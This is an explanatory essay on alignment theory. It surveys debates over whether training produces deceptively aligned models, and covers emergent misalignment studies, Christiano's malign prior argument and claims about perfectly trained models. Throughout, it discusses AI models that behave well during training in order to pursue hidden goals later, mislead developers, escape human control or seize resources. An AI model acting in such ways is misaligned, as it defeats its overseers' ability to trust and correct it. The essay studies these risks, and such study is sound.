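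An underfit model may lack a detailed grasp of the objective. On Hubinger's account, the deceptive model's advantage is that it acts on everything it knows about what the developers want. If it knows little, this advantage is small, and a model with a crude proxy may do about as well. The high-path-dependence argument still doesn't require a perfect optimum, only that at some point during training the model understands the objective better than its proxies capture it.

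The third premise, that all three kinds of model perform equally well, is the most fragile. A deceptive model that uses some of its computation to work out how to behave has less left for the task. This would not affect performance if model size were unlimited, but it should reduce the performance of a fixed-size network that still makes mistakes, so the three kinds would no longer perform exactly equally.

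### How much is a shorter goal worth?

Carlsmith makes rough estimates of both effects. If a model has 2^50 concepts (about 10^15), it can give each a different 50-bit label. Any model that does well already has a concept of the training objective, so making this concept its goal should take about 50 bits. A deceptive model could save at most those 50 bits, or 50 parameters out of a trillion at one parameter per bit. Even if the model needs extra room to represent the concept, Carlsmith estimates that the saving is at most a millionth of its parameters.

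To estimate how much computation deception uses, Carlsmith imagines a network that performs at most 10,000 sequential steps for each input. If the deceptive model uses ten of them to decide to go along with training, it loses about 0.1 percent of its computation. This loss seems larger than the saving, and Carlsmith expects it to grow if the model must also keep checking whether it has a real opportunity to escape human control.

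However, 50 bits is small only relative to the size of the network. If two models predict the data equally well, a 50-bit advantage gives an ideal learner odds of about 10^15 to one, and more data never changes those odds. The advantage disappears quickly if the favored model predicts slightly worse. Suppose its extra reasoning hurts prediction as much as removing 0.1 percent of the parameters from a model of Chinchilla's size. Under the scaling law as refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, the loss would rise by about 0.00004 bits per token. For an ideal learner, that would cancel the 50-bit advantage after roughly 1.2 million tokens, a negligible part of a modern training run.

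This calculation is crude, because a deceptive model might not need to repeat the reasoning for every token and the scaling law is about predicting text. Still, a difference in loss far too small to notice in practice can turn the simplicity argument from overwhelming to worthless. Gradient descent may not respond to such a difference either, or to 50 spare parameters. Carlsmith suspects that in a run with a lot of slack, both effects are negligible next to larger influences. They may matter more early in training, when a model has fewer useful parameters and less computation to spare.

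Hubinger accepts that it is unknown how large an advantage deceptive models have. A modest change to training might be enough to reverse a 10-bit advantage, but if the advantage is 10,000 bits, developers might have to redesign training altogether.

If training strongly preferred short goals, and the shortest long-term goal happened to be making as much hydrogen as possible, we should also expect models to end up with that goal even if their training was all about gold coins. Carlsmith finds this hard to believe. We could reply that goals related to the training are easier for the network to specify, but then the intended goal would be easier to specify too.

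### What more training cannot fix

Underfitting weakens the case for a tie between a deceptive model and an aligned one, but training for longer on more data doesn't solve the problem. If the two models behave identically in training, more examples of the same kind don't change the odds between them, as in the two-hypothesis example. A low error rate doesn't help either, since a few well-timed errors barely change it.

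Developers may be unable to train on every situation in which a deceptive model would misbehave, because, as Hubinger points out, they can recognise some situations that they cannot create. In an example from Paul Christiano, a model could behave well until someone shows it the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors are unknown. Developers could check the primes by multiplying them, but they would have to find them before putting them in the training data. To cover every such situation, developers would therefore need unlimited computation as well as unlimited data.

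If developers catch a model misbehaving and train it not to, the model may become less deceptive, or it may become more careful about when to misbehave. Hubinger expects the second because it is a smaller change.

For similar reasons, Carlsmith is wary of taking comfort in slack, where training only weakly favors the highest reward. Slack makes us less certain what the model's goals will be, but that isn't evidence that they will be good. Carlsmith tentatively prefers less slack, so that developers can at least better predict the model's goals.

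Deception also might not protect a model's goal. If the goal's content no longer affects performance, other influences in training, such as weight decay, could change it without penalty. Carlsmith credits this objection to Katja Grace. A model that expected its goal to drift would have less reason to deceive, so this objection, unlike those about underfitting, gets stronger as training gets longer.

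### Counting goals, functions and programs

Many versions of the argument rely on counting. In what Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument, few goals lead a model to perform well without deception, while almost any long-term goal can lead it to perform well deceptively. Deceptive models therefore outnumber non-deceptive ones among those with high reward, so we should expect training to produce a deceptive one.

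Carlsmith doesn't fully accept this inference, because training may favour one whole class of models over another. If Bob likes Mexican food best, we shouldn't expect him to eat Chinese food just because his town has ten times as many Chinese restaurants. Selection can also overcome a very large difference in numbers. If there were 2^100 deceptive goals for every non-deceptive one, 100 steps of gradient descent that each halved the remaining possibilities would make up the difference. But no number of steps will help unless training penalises deceptive models for something, such as their extra reasoning.

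Carlsmith finds a looser version of the argument persuasive. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up deceptive, so without a good reason to think training avoids them all, the possibility deserves substantial weight. Carlsmith puts the overall probability of deception at about 25 percent for a somewhat better than human model that pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, and was trained with ordinary pre-training and human feedback on long real-world tasks.

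In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that the same reasoning would prove neural networks can't generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. The number of functions that get all 992 right has about 430 million digits. Practically all of these functions get most other problems wrong, yet the network learned to solve problems it had not seen.

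Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit their training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new data. The parameters of these networks were often close to those of networks that generalised well. Ordinary training didn't lead to these bad solutions, although they were available, and it produced networks with 98.5 percent accuracy on new data.

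Belrose and Pope conclude that we have no good reason to treat every solution as equally likely. They also doubt that a network has a separate goal that we could replace without changing the rest of the network. They think a network learns many context-specific habits, and that a "goal" is our summary of the resulting behaviour. They put the chance that deceptive alignment arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

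Hubinger replied that counting functions is never sound, and that Belrose and Pope should have counted the algorithms that produce them. In the addition example, suppose a general program for addition needs 500 bits. Among programs exactly 20,000 bits long, the other 19,500 bits can take any value, so 2^19,500 programs add. A program that stores the 992 answers needs about 14,200 bits for the answers alone, so at most 2^5,800 programs memorise. Programs that add therefore outnumber programs that memorise by about 2^13,700 to 1, although far more functions memorise than add.

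Steven Byrnes gives a good answer to the parody in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. He observes that counting programs and preferring simple ones are equivalent, so the overfitting example doesn't refute Hubinger's argument about short goals. He adds that deception still adds running time, which a count of programs doesn't measure.

The reply also makes the argument depend on trained networks occurring about as often as programs of a corresponding length, which nobody has established. Belrose objected that gradient descent works very differently from Solomonoff induction, and asked why the argument didn't use researchers' existing mathematical models of the biases of real networks instead. Hubinger agreed that counting parameter settings of real networks would be better, but thought we don't understand them well enough to do it. Mingard and colleagues'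 experiments support this kind of counting for simple image tasks, but they couldn't measure disadvantages of much more than 20 bits, and nobody knows how to tell which parameter settings make a network deceptive.

Belrose and Pope have therefore refuted one way of estimating the chance of deception, but haven't shown that the chance is low. They rely heavily on the fact that trained networks usually generalise as people want. Byrnes replies that those networks were too simple to deceive anyone. An agent playing CoinRun can't plan to please its developers now and pursue another goal later, so its good behaviour on new levels is weak evidence about a model that can.

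### The first solution that works

A real training run doesn't compare all possible models, so Carlsmith also considers which goals training would reach along the way. A model might acquire a long-term goal for some ordinary reason. For example, training it to do science might give it a general desire to understand the universe. Once it learned how training works, it would have a reason to do what training rewards. This route doesn't require unlimited data or computation, since the model only has to do well enough with that goal for the goal to survive until the model understands its situation.

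In another possibility, close to Hubinger's, the model comes to understand training before it has a goal that earns the highest reward, and the nearest change that would fix this may be to turn it into a deceiver. Here slack does matter, because if a run can end with less than the highest reward, no such change is needed. Gradient descent would also have to reach deception by small steps, and a half-formed plan to deceive the developers may earn no extra reward, just as a nearly complete solution to the parity problem does no better than guessing.

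Carlsmith adds that earlier training will have given the model habits that roughly match what the developers reward, so an honest goal may be closer to those habits than a deceptive one. This is especially plausible if the model has a tangle of habits instead of one separate goal. But there are many more deceptive goals than honest ones, and one of them might be closer still.

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argues that even very hard training on an exact objective doesn't give a system that objective as its own goal. He reasons that real training is a bounded search that looks through solutions in some order, and that the first ones to do well on the objective will not have internalised it. His main example is evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but produced people who want food, sex and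 friendship, and use contraception.

If Yudkowsky is right, the fact that real training never reaches an optimum doesn't refute the case for misalignment. Hubinger's crude proxies are an example of what Yudkowsky expects a bounded search to find first. But Yudkowsky's claim is about misalignment in general, and a model with the wrong goal is deceptive only if the goal reaches far enough into the future, and the model understands enough about training, to make deception worthwhile.

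The evidence on search order is mixed. Small transformers learn to move the first auxiliary verb before they learn the real rule for English questions. But in the experiment with handwritten characters, the more general method came first and then faded. In CoinRun, according to a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Lauro Langosco and colleagues fixed the agent's mistake by randomising the coin's position in only a few percent of training episodes. Countless strange rules would also have fitted those episodes, yet the agent learned to go for the coin. Which working solution training finds first evidently depends a good deal on the data and on what the network already knows. Unlike evolution, which had no human concepts to start from, a language model acquires many of them before anyone trains it to pursue a goal.

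### Narrow and general misbehaviour

Nobody can yet measure whether gradient descent is more likely to find deceptive or aligned solutions in a highly capable model, but researchers can compare simpler pairs of solutions that fit the same training data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that language models trained further on code with security flaws also began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. A model can fit these training examples in at least two ways, by writing bad code but otherwise behaving normally, or by behaving badly in general.

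Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) used the effect to study inductive bias in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They first had to show that a model could learn the narrow solution. An earlier online report, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, explains that they did this with harmful medical advice by adding a KL divergence penalty for changes in the model's behaviour in other domains. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally.

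The general solution was more efficient, because it needed smaller changes to the parameters, and more stable, because disturbing those parameters did less damage. This is close to Varma and colleagues' explanation of grokking, in which training gradually favours the circuit that reaches the same result with a smaller parameter norm. The bias toward the general solution appears in training runs of ordinary length, so unlike Hubinger's comparison of goals, it doesn't depend on an imagined optimum.

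A comment on *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* suggests why training on bad medical advice favours behaving badly in general over behaving badly only on medical questions. A narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others, and occasionally fails to. It then gives very low probability to the harmful answer in its training data and incurs a large loss. A model that always behaves badly never makes this error. If this is right, the two solutions are not training-equivalent, and training favours the general one partly because it fits the data better.

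*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 learning-rate schedules with one model and one type of data. None produced a model that fitted the data at least as well and was also better aligned in general, so none reached the narrow solution without a worse fit. Another paper by Soligo and colleagues found that models made misaligned in different ways ended up with similar internal representations of misalignment. Both results fit low path dependence better than high, although 29 schedules cover very few of the possible routes through training.

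Other researchers find the effect less robust. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), narrow training made models misaligned, and a few good examples seemed to realign them almost immediately. But this quick recovery depended on surface features of the data, such as answer length. After the researchers evened out these features without changing the meaning, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. They also found no stable internal sign that reliably predicted when misalignment would begin. Some of the apparent change in character may be a response to the style of the examples.

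Even if the preference for general solutions is real, we can't infer from it whether training favours deceptive alignment. Both solutions in these experiments are misaligned, and the training data reward bad behaviour openly, whereas a deceptive model would have to learn its goal from data that reward good behaviour. A single general trait can also produce conditional behaviour, according to another comment on *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. For instance, a disposition to do whatever scores well leads to honest work on easy problems and cheating on hard ones. So even if training disfavours conditional rules, that wouldn't necessarily prevent a model from behaving well now and badly later.

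*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo et al.) reports that experts surveyed before emergent misalignment was widely known failed to predict it. If experts can't predict how a language model will generalise from a few thousand bad examples, we shouldn't put much trust in anyone's estimate of how many bits separate a deceptive goal from an honest one.

### Training on stories about well-behaved AI

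Developers might try to change which solution training converges to. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text with different amounts of discussion about AI. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often in test questions, while extra documents about AI behaving well reduced the rate of such choices from 45 to 9 percent. Later training to make the models useful assistants weakened the difference but did not remove it.

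The experiment measures a model's answers about what it would do in a described situation, and those answers depend a lot on the descriptions of AI behavior in its training text. The results are therefore good evidence that the starting point for later training can be adjusted, and that Hubinger's "default" depends partly on the choice of text. They are weak evidence about deception, because models of this size are probably not capable of a long-term plan to mislead their developers.

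Critics of the method have raised the tie again, since a story about an AI that behaves well could be about an honest AI or about one that is waiting for its chance. One answer is to include stories in which the AI has many clear opportunities to seize power and never takes them. Suppose a deceptive character would act on 1 percent of its opportunities. Each one it passes up then lowers the deceptive hypothesis's score by about 0.0145 bits, so roughly 2,100 of them erase a 30-bit lead. But if the character would act only when it is certain nobody is testing it, the deceptive hypothesis predicts the same stories as the honest one and keeps its lead.

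## Does the malign prior argument apply to learners that can be run?

A deceptive model behaves well in training until it has a chance to do otherwise. Paul Christiano's malign prior argument, from a 2016 blog post, is that something similar could happen inside Solomonoff induction, which involves no gradient descent. The universal prior gives some weight to every program, including programs that contain whole worlds of intelligent agents. Some of those agents might predict our data correctly for a long time in order to mislead us at one important moment. Christiano thought that if we used the prior for an important decision, such agents would probably control the largest part of it. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, so much of the later debate has been about whether the argument applies to learners that can be run.

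### How agents inside a program could steer a prediction

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument in more detail. Suppose we use a Solomonoff inductor to predict what a person will type next, and an important decision depends on the prediction.

1. A short program can contain a whole universe. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells switches on and off by one simple rule about neighbouring cells, yet very rich patterns develop. The universal prior ignores running time, so it doesn't matter how long such a universe takes to run.
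2. Agents with preferences may evolve in the universe and spread through it. The program doesn't have to describe them, because they arise from its rules.
3. The agents may discover that their universe has simple laws, and infer that it has weight in the universal prior. They can work out which parts of their universe a short program would read out as its output, and take control of those parts.
4. They look for worlds where someone is using the universal prior to make an important decision, and they output correct predictions of that person's data. Their program keeps its weight while less accurate ones lose theirs.
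5. When the decision comes, they output a false prediction that leads the person to act as they wish.

The simplest way to predict a person's typing could involve simulating another universe, odd as that seems. Xu illustrates this with an awkward programming language that ignores every letter unless the programmer types it ten times in a row, but has a built-in command that runs text as ordinary Python. The shortest way to write almost any program in this language is to type that command, repeating each letter ten times, and put normal Python after it. If the awkward language had safety features that Python lacks, the shortest programs would bypass them.

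One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then turns malign must be longer than one that only predicts correctly, because it has to include the switch. Xu replies that the program needs no extra code for the switch, because the agents it simulates decide to switch for their own reasons, just as they decide everything else. The objection therefore fails, but we still need to know whether a program that describes our data by simulating the agents' universe is shorter than one that only predicts the data correctly.

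Xu estimates that a program that simulates a universe with agents and reads out the data would be very short, probably 10 to 1,000 bytes. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have written the Game of Life in as little as 6 bytes, depending on the language. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a way of reading out the data. By the time we used the prior to make an important decision, the observations would contain at least a million bytes of information about our situation, so describing a universe with agents would use only a small part of the available length. But an honest program could also use those million bytes to describe our situation, so the comparison doesn't show that the honest hypothesis is longer.

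The agents' real advantage comes from considering only worlds where someone uses the universal prior to decide something important, on a machine that gives the agents' own universe a short program. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion worlds use a suitable machine, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Focusing on these cases saves the agents 30 to 40 bits compared with a program that has to specify them some other way. That is a large advantage between otherwise equal programs, but it is small compared with the uncertainty of nearly 8,000 bits in Xu's estimate of the universe itself.

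Critics have also questioned whether the agents could control the output. The agents see only their own universe, and nothing in it reveals how the program turns that universe's contents into output. For example, a machine with ten internal states, one input tape and two tapes for its calculations, all with binary symbols, needs 80 separate instructions about output. Each can be "write 0", "write 1" or "write nothing", so the agents face 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. Christiano answers that honest programs have the same difficulty, because very few output rules happen to record one particular camera or keyboard on Earth. The agents only need to control the output under a larger share of the possible rules than that, and they can prepare for many rules at once.

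### Comparing the two descriptions

*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, by Cole Wyeth, quotes a more careful comparison by the computer engineer Wei Dai. Predictoria is the world where someone uses the universal prior, and Adversaria is the world whose inhabitants want to interfere. Dai assumes that both worlds follow the same laws of physics, P, from different starting conditions. Dai also assumes that Adversaria's inhabitants run a trillion physical reconstructions of Predictoria with hidden devices that can alter events. Each hypothesis about Predictoria's data then has three parts.

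| Part of the description | Honest hypothesis | Simulation hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | K(P) | K(P) |
| Starting conditions, given the laws | Those of Predictoria | Those of Adversaria |
| Pointer to the source of the data | To the planet in its own universe | To one reconstruction in Adversaria |

The first terms are identical. Dai expects the second terms to be similar, because the program only needs to contain the conditions from which Adversaria develops, and Adversaria's technology and plans follow from those conditions. The totals should then be nearly equal for a single reconstruction, and Dai argues that a trillion reconstructions together would overwhelm the honest hypothesis.

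The pointer makes this last step doubtful. Picking out one of a trillion reconstructions takes about 40 bits, which reduces each one's weight by a factor of about a trillion. If a 100-bit pointer is enough to find the project that runs the reconstructions, and another 40 bits select one of them, then all trillion together have about as much weight as a single reconstruction with a 100-bit pointer. Wyeth makes the same point in the comments, where another participant had assumed that more simulations always mean more weight.

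Dai also assumes that Adversaria and Predictoria share the same physics. If their laws differ, the simulation hypothesis has to specify both sets, which takes more bits. Wyeth once thought this settled the matter, since the simulation hypothesis seemed to need a pointer to our planet too. But Adversaria's inhabitants would reconstruct only places with decision makers, so most of that pointer needs no extra bits. The honest hypothesis has to distinguish our sensors from every other possible source of data, such as the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. The comparison therefore depends on whether Adversaria's laws take more bits to specify than a pointer to us.

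Wyeth also gives a reason why the agents' lead can't be very large. Suppose Adversaria's laws take 200 bits, an honest pointer to our planet takes 350, and picking out our planet from those with decision makers takes only 50. The simulation hypothesis then takes 250 bits, 100 fewer than the honest pointer. But an honest program could contain the same 200-bit laws, run them to find out what intelligent life looks like, and use the result to locate us. That program would also take roughly 250 bits, so nearly all of the agents' lead would disappear.

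This leaves the argument logically possible but far from established. It arises because Solomonoff induction treats the learner as separate from the universe it predicts. We know that anything making predictions about our universe must be a physical part of it, but the universal prior doesn't include this assumption, so it assigns low probability to its data coming from a robot or a brain. Wyeth compares this to someone who believes the mind is separate from the physical world, is amazed not to be a rock, and concludes that a being like themselves must have created the universe.

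### Agents who cannot compute the prior

The agents live inside a program, so they can't run Solomonoff induction or simulate anyone who does. The blogger nostalgebraist based a 2024 objection on this. The agents can simulate only people who use a computable substitute for the universal prior, and they may have no influence over that substitute, though they can study it. Their behaviour does affect the true prior, but they can't calculate what effect they want to have on it.

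Programs that have to evolve life before they produce anything relevant may have no influence on the predictions of a learner that can be run. A practical substitute for the ideal learner has to give answers in a reasonable time, so it will favour fast programs, or at least abandon very slow ones, and programs that evolve life first are extremely slow. If we ran the first million programs for a million steps each, one that had not yet reached its first output would contribute nothing to the prediction.

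The agents face a second difficulty if they try to watch the substitute being used. Their simulation has to include our universe, the learner in it, and the programs the learner runs, one of which is the agents' own universe. Each layer also includes galaxies or other programs irrelevant to the prediction, so the innermost copy of the agents' universe runs much more slowly than the original. By the time the simulation reaches the moment when the learner reads the agents' output, the agents may have written that output long ago and be unable to change it.

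A commenter replied that the agents don't need a full simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals officials will trust, and exploit the other experts' weaknesses, without building a copy of the government. Similarly, manipulating a search may take much less computation than running it. This is a good answer to the claim that such a gap is hard to imagine. However, the other nine experts can do the same, so the strategy works reliably only for an expert who is better at it than the rest. The agents would likewise have to be better at influencing the prior than every other program with the same aim. The reply also doesn't help if the learner has already discarded slow programs.

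Commenters disagreed about whether the self-reference is fatal. The agents reason about a learner that reasons about them, and each approximation contains a rougher one. Nostalgebraist suspects this is a singular perturbation problem, so that even a very good approximation may behave differently from the ideal. A commenter who disagreed pointed to chess programs, which have to consider what an opponent thinks they will do. Some play well even though they treat the deeper layers of this reasoning as random moves.

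Reflective oracles make the self-reference precise. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the oracle, and it avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. For example, if a program queries the oracle about its own output and then outputs the opposite, the only consistent answer is a coin toss. The proof that such oracles exist is similar to the proof that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy.

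Critics replied that an oracle's answers might be too random for the agents to send a message through the prior. If the agents tried to fulfil the oracle's predictions instead of defying them, many consistent answers might exist, and the theory does not determine which one the oracle gives. The defender answered that if only two of 2^100 possible actions are consistent, the oracle still provides 99 bits of information. Both sides agreed that they needed a proper mathematical model, which neither had. Reflective oracles therefore show that this kind of self-reference can be consistent, but not that agents could use it to control a prediction.

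The defender also suggested using a computable prior, built from a finite set of programs that all finish, chosen so that some contain universes with clever agents. In principle, the agents could then reason about the prior exactly. This answers the objection about uncomputability but not the one about speed, because the programs would have to run long enough for life to evolve.

Another commenter largely accepted nostalgebraist's criticism but thought the hypothetical was confused rather than the argument wrong. Whether an uncomputable prior is malign depends on how we get access to it, which approximation we use, and how much anyone else cares about decisions made with it, so there may be no single answer about "the" universal prior. A proof about the risk to someone with a magical device that computes the true prior would not automatically apply to someone with a time-limited program.

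### What Adversaria would need

Wyeth ends up taking the argument more seriously than before but lists many conditions it must meet. Adversaria must have a short program, and intelligent life must evolve there rather than be written in, because a program with a built-in definition of intelligence could point to us directly. Life should also evolve fairly early, since a pointer to a very late time may be long. The inhabitants must have a great deal of computing power and want to influence other universes, a desire Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. Predictoria must at least be computable, and its inhabitants must be able to reason about Adversaria, or Adversaria's threats and promises would not affect them.

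Some of these conditions are easier to meet than they look. Specifying a late time takes a long description only if the exact time matters. Xu notes that some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, so a civilization that lasts long enough could arrange to be ready at one of those times.

Another condition is that different groups of agents don't cancel each other out. If agents in a hundred equally simple universes want different things from the same decision, they may have no combined effect. Xu suggests that each group could try to intervene with a probability of 1 percent, which carries a penalty of less than 7 bits and gives it a hundredth of the expected gains. Wyeth thinks agents in computable universes would find this coordination hard because they can't calculate the prior they are competing over.

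Each time the agents could have intervened and didn't, the hypothesis that they will intervene loses some weight. Dai suggests that the agents could stop a simulation after intervening and start another from an untouched copy, so that some simulations always match everything observed so far. Wyeth answers that the hypothesis still needs bits to specify the moment of intervention. He guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice, and he isn't sure whether the question matters for alignment.

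### Would a penalty for slow programs help?

The speed prior of Filan and colleagues penalizes a program by one bit for each doubling of its running time, so the penalty grows slowly. A program that runs for 10^100 steps loses about 332 bits, while Xu's estimates for the length of the agents' universe differ by thousands of bits. If the agents' program takes a trillion times as long as an honest simulation of our universe, it loses only about 40 bits more than the simulation does.

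The speed penalty helps more when an honest predictor uses shortcuts instead of simulating a universe from the beginning. If the predictor needs only 10^12 steps, the penalty gives it an advantage of about 292 bits over a program that takes 10^100 steps, so it gets more weight unless its own program is more than 292 bits longer. A speed prior therefore makes it harder for the agents to control the predictions, but doesn't guarantee that they fail.

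A strict time limit is more effective. No program could simulate a universe until life evolved within any practical limit, so the limit excludes Christiano's agents. But as a commenter on Wyeth's post pointed out, it also excludes our own universe as a hypothesis, because simulating it exactly takes far too long. The remaining programs are whichever ones predict well within the limit, not physical theories in the usual sense, and we can't assume that they generalise as a true theory would.

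Bushnaq didn't see this as a drawback, because most science outside particle physics also consists of efficient approximations, and we want an efficient predictor that works. The commenter replied that scientists judge a theory by its own simplicity, without counting the approximations needed to calculate its consequences. For example, the difficulty of simulating a forest doesn't make the theory of evolution less plausible. If the commenter is right, a time limit makes the learner safer against slow agents but moves it away from the notion of simplicity that made Solomonoff induction attractive.

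A fast program might also reason about agents in another universe without simulating them, by working out in general terms what they would want and adjusting its predictions accordingly. A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* doubts that this saves much, and asks whether the program wouldn't still have to simulate the agents. The answer presumably depends on how detailed the manipulation has to be. General facts about what agents tend to want may take little computation to derive, but a false prediction that changes one particular decision on Earth takes much more.

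Hubinger has a different worry about speed, which Xu summarises. A fast program can search for another algorithm and then run it, and a speed prior penalises the total time. Suppose a search finds a working algorithm after 1,000 steps, and that algorithm takes 100 steps to answer a question. Searching for the fastest algorithm would take 10,000 steps, and that algorithm would answer in 10. For a single question, the first option takes 1,100 steps in total and the second takes 10,010, so a speed prior favours the slower algorithm that was easier to find. That algorithm could in principle use its extra steps for planning of its own.

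In this example the order reverses after 100 questions, when both options have used 11,000 steps. A penalty on total time therefore selects for fast inner algorithms only if the learner uses them often enough to save more time than it spent finding them. A fast algorithm with the wrong goal is still dangerous, but it has less computation to spare for anything that doesn't help it predict.

Xu also discusses choosing the universal machine at random, for instance by making it depend on precise historical data. The agents would then have to simulate our history in detail to learn which machine we used, and they would lose most of the 30 to 40 bits they save by targeting suitable worlds. This works only if simulating our history takes them a lot of computation and the different groups of agents can't cooperate. It also doesn't affect inner algorithms that don't depend on our choice of machine.

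### A better learner inside a worse one

The part of the argument that matters most for real systems doesn't depend on other universes. If a learner made the best possible use of its computation, no inner program could predict better by being more efficient. Real learners fall far short of this, so their search may find an algorithm that learns or plans more efficiently than the search itself. The commenter who defended Christiano's argument against nostalgebraist regards this as the general problem and the malign prior as an extreme case.

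In the comments on Wyeth's post, Bushnaq argued that induction over programs should favor a program over an inner learner that has discovered it, because a general learner is almost never the shortest way to write that program. The reply was that describing a complicated world can take far more bits than describing a method for learning about it.

Both points are right, but at different stages of learning. Suppose a full description of the world takes a million bits and a general learning method takes 10,000. The description starts 990,000 bits behind the method but makes no mistakes, while the method loses up to a million bits through mistakes as it learns. After losing 100,000 bits, the method is still 890,000 ahead. The description overtakes it only once the method has learned nearly everything, and finishes about 10,000 bits ahead. A learner with limited data may never get that far, and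 until then it depends on the inner method, including that method's own preferences among hypotheses.

In *Better priors as a safety problem*, Christiano applies a related concern to neural networks. A network's built-in prior differs from the one we would choose, so the network needs more data and generalises in ways we wouldn't endorse. A universal prior eventually makes up for such differences with unlimited data, but it helps much less when data are finite. Christiano thinks the wrong prior probably puts aligned systems at a disadvantage even if every developer uses networks, though this isn't obvious. His reason is that the network's prior may suit agents with certain simple goals better than systems that have to answer the questions people care about.

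Training can produce efficient learners inside a network. In the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues, gradient descent found an inner learner that needed much less data than gradient descent itself for that type of problem. Nothing suggests that this inner learner had goals or any reason to make a false prediction, so experiments of this kind provide no evidence that such learners would be malign.

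An inner process can distort a system's goals without planning to deceive anyone. Some game-playing programs search through possible moves and use a learned estimate of how good each position is. Suppose a similar system plans in the real world, and its estimate overvalues money because money was useful in training. The search will then favour plans that bring in money, and the system will act as if it wanted money for its own sake, even though its developers specified the right goal. This is an ordinary error in a learned component, and more varied data or better regularisation could reduce it.

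David Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, holds that the original worry about simulations doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction's universal prior, because a more general argument can replace it. An AI could reason in ordinary terms that powerful agents have strong motives to simulate it, and conclude that it is probably in one of their simulations. It might then do what it thinks they want. A system that acts on its beliefs can't easily refuse, because a manipulated belief seems to it like any other belief about the world.

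This version of the argument depends on how the AI reasons about itself, and it is weakest for systems like today's. The original argument assumes the learner has a fixed prior and acts on whatever that prior favours. A language model trained further by reinforcement learning has no separate part that calculates which universe it is in, and it can consider the possibility of manipulation before acting, as people do. A commenter on Wyeth's post had argued that almost any slightly wrong prior could be exploited, but later agreed that a real AI would probably not be a simple Bayesian reasoner with a fixed prior. That makes this failure less likely, but an AI that reasons by a mixture of learned habits could still be persuaded by a bad argument about simulations.

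## What do claims about perfectly trained models say about models that are never perfectly trained?

The malign prior argument is about a learner with a particular prior, but many other alignment claims are about the model that would get the best possible score on some training objective. These include worrying claims, such as the prediction that a perfect reward-maximiser would take control of its own reward, and reassuring ones, such as proofs that a certain kind of learner eventually becomes safe. Real models never reach the optimum, so each claim needs a further argument before it applies to them.

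### Aligned at optimum

Hubinger calls a training objective outer aligned at optimum if every model that scores perfectly on it is at least trying to do what we want. This depends only on the objective. Inner alignment concerns whether the trained model pursues that objective or something else.

The definition of alignment at optimum only works with unlimited data. On a finite dataset, a model that has memorised the answers scores perfectly and could do anything on other inputs. The definition also has to cover everything the model does. For any perfect model, we can imagine another that gives the same answers but first breaks into the computer it runs on. If the loss depends only on the answers, both models are optimal, so no objective is aligned at optimum. Hubinger's solution is to count every channel through which the model can affect the world as part of its output.

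Hubinger accepts that practical training will never reach a perfect loss, but still thinks it is valuable to know that the optimum is good because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what we care about when we optimize it hard. If the optimum is good, optimizing harder can't lead to disaster at the extreme. A model that hasn't reached the optimum may still pursue a crude proxy or deceive its developers.

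A guarantee about perfectly trained models doesn't cover nearly perfect ones. A model that answers 999,999 of a million questions correctly has an almost perfect score, but the definition doesn't limit what it does with the last one. An imperfect model can also be safer than a perfect one. Getting the best possible score on "do the best possible science" might require taking over the world to get more computers and laboratories, while a model far from that optimum might just write good papers.

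Hubinger used the definition to argue for training a model to imitate a person who can consult copies of the model. Perfect training would produce the equivalent of a large tree of people consulting one another, which we can at least reason about. If developers instead train models to win a person's approval, or to win debates in front of a judge, nobody knows what perfect performance looks like, and some false claims may be easier to defend than true ones. But real training would never produce the perfect tree. If each simulated person departs from the real one in 1 percent of consultations, a tree of 1,000 consultations contains about ten errors, and the definition doesn't guarantee that they are harmless.

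### Is perfect prediction safe?

Hubinger also reasoned that a model with the lowest possible loss on a prediction task would have to do something like Bayesian inference with the universal prior. If that prior is malign, perfect prediction is unsafe.

*Prediction can be outer aligned at optimum* rejects this inference. Universal priors built on different machines give different predictions, so inference with one of them is not the same as perfect prediction. A model that answers every question correctly cannot give a manipulative answer, because that answer would be wrong. Agents inside the prior must give up accuracy when they manipulate someone, so a model under their influence is not optimal.

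A commenter on the post put it more simply: with infinite data, Solomonoff induction is not malign in the usual sense, whichever universal machine it uses. The danger is that simulated agents take over after a finite amount of data, and what happens in the infinite limit then no longer matters. So the worry is about a learner with unlimited computation and limited data, and it gets weaker if the data is unlimited too.

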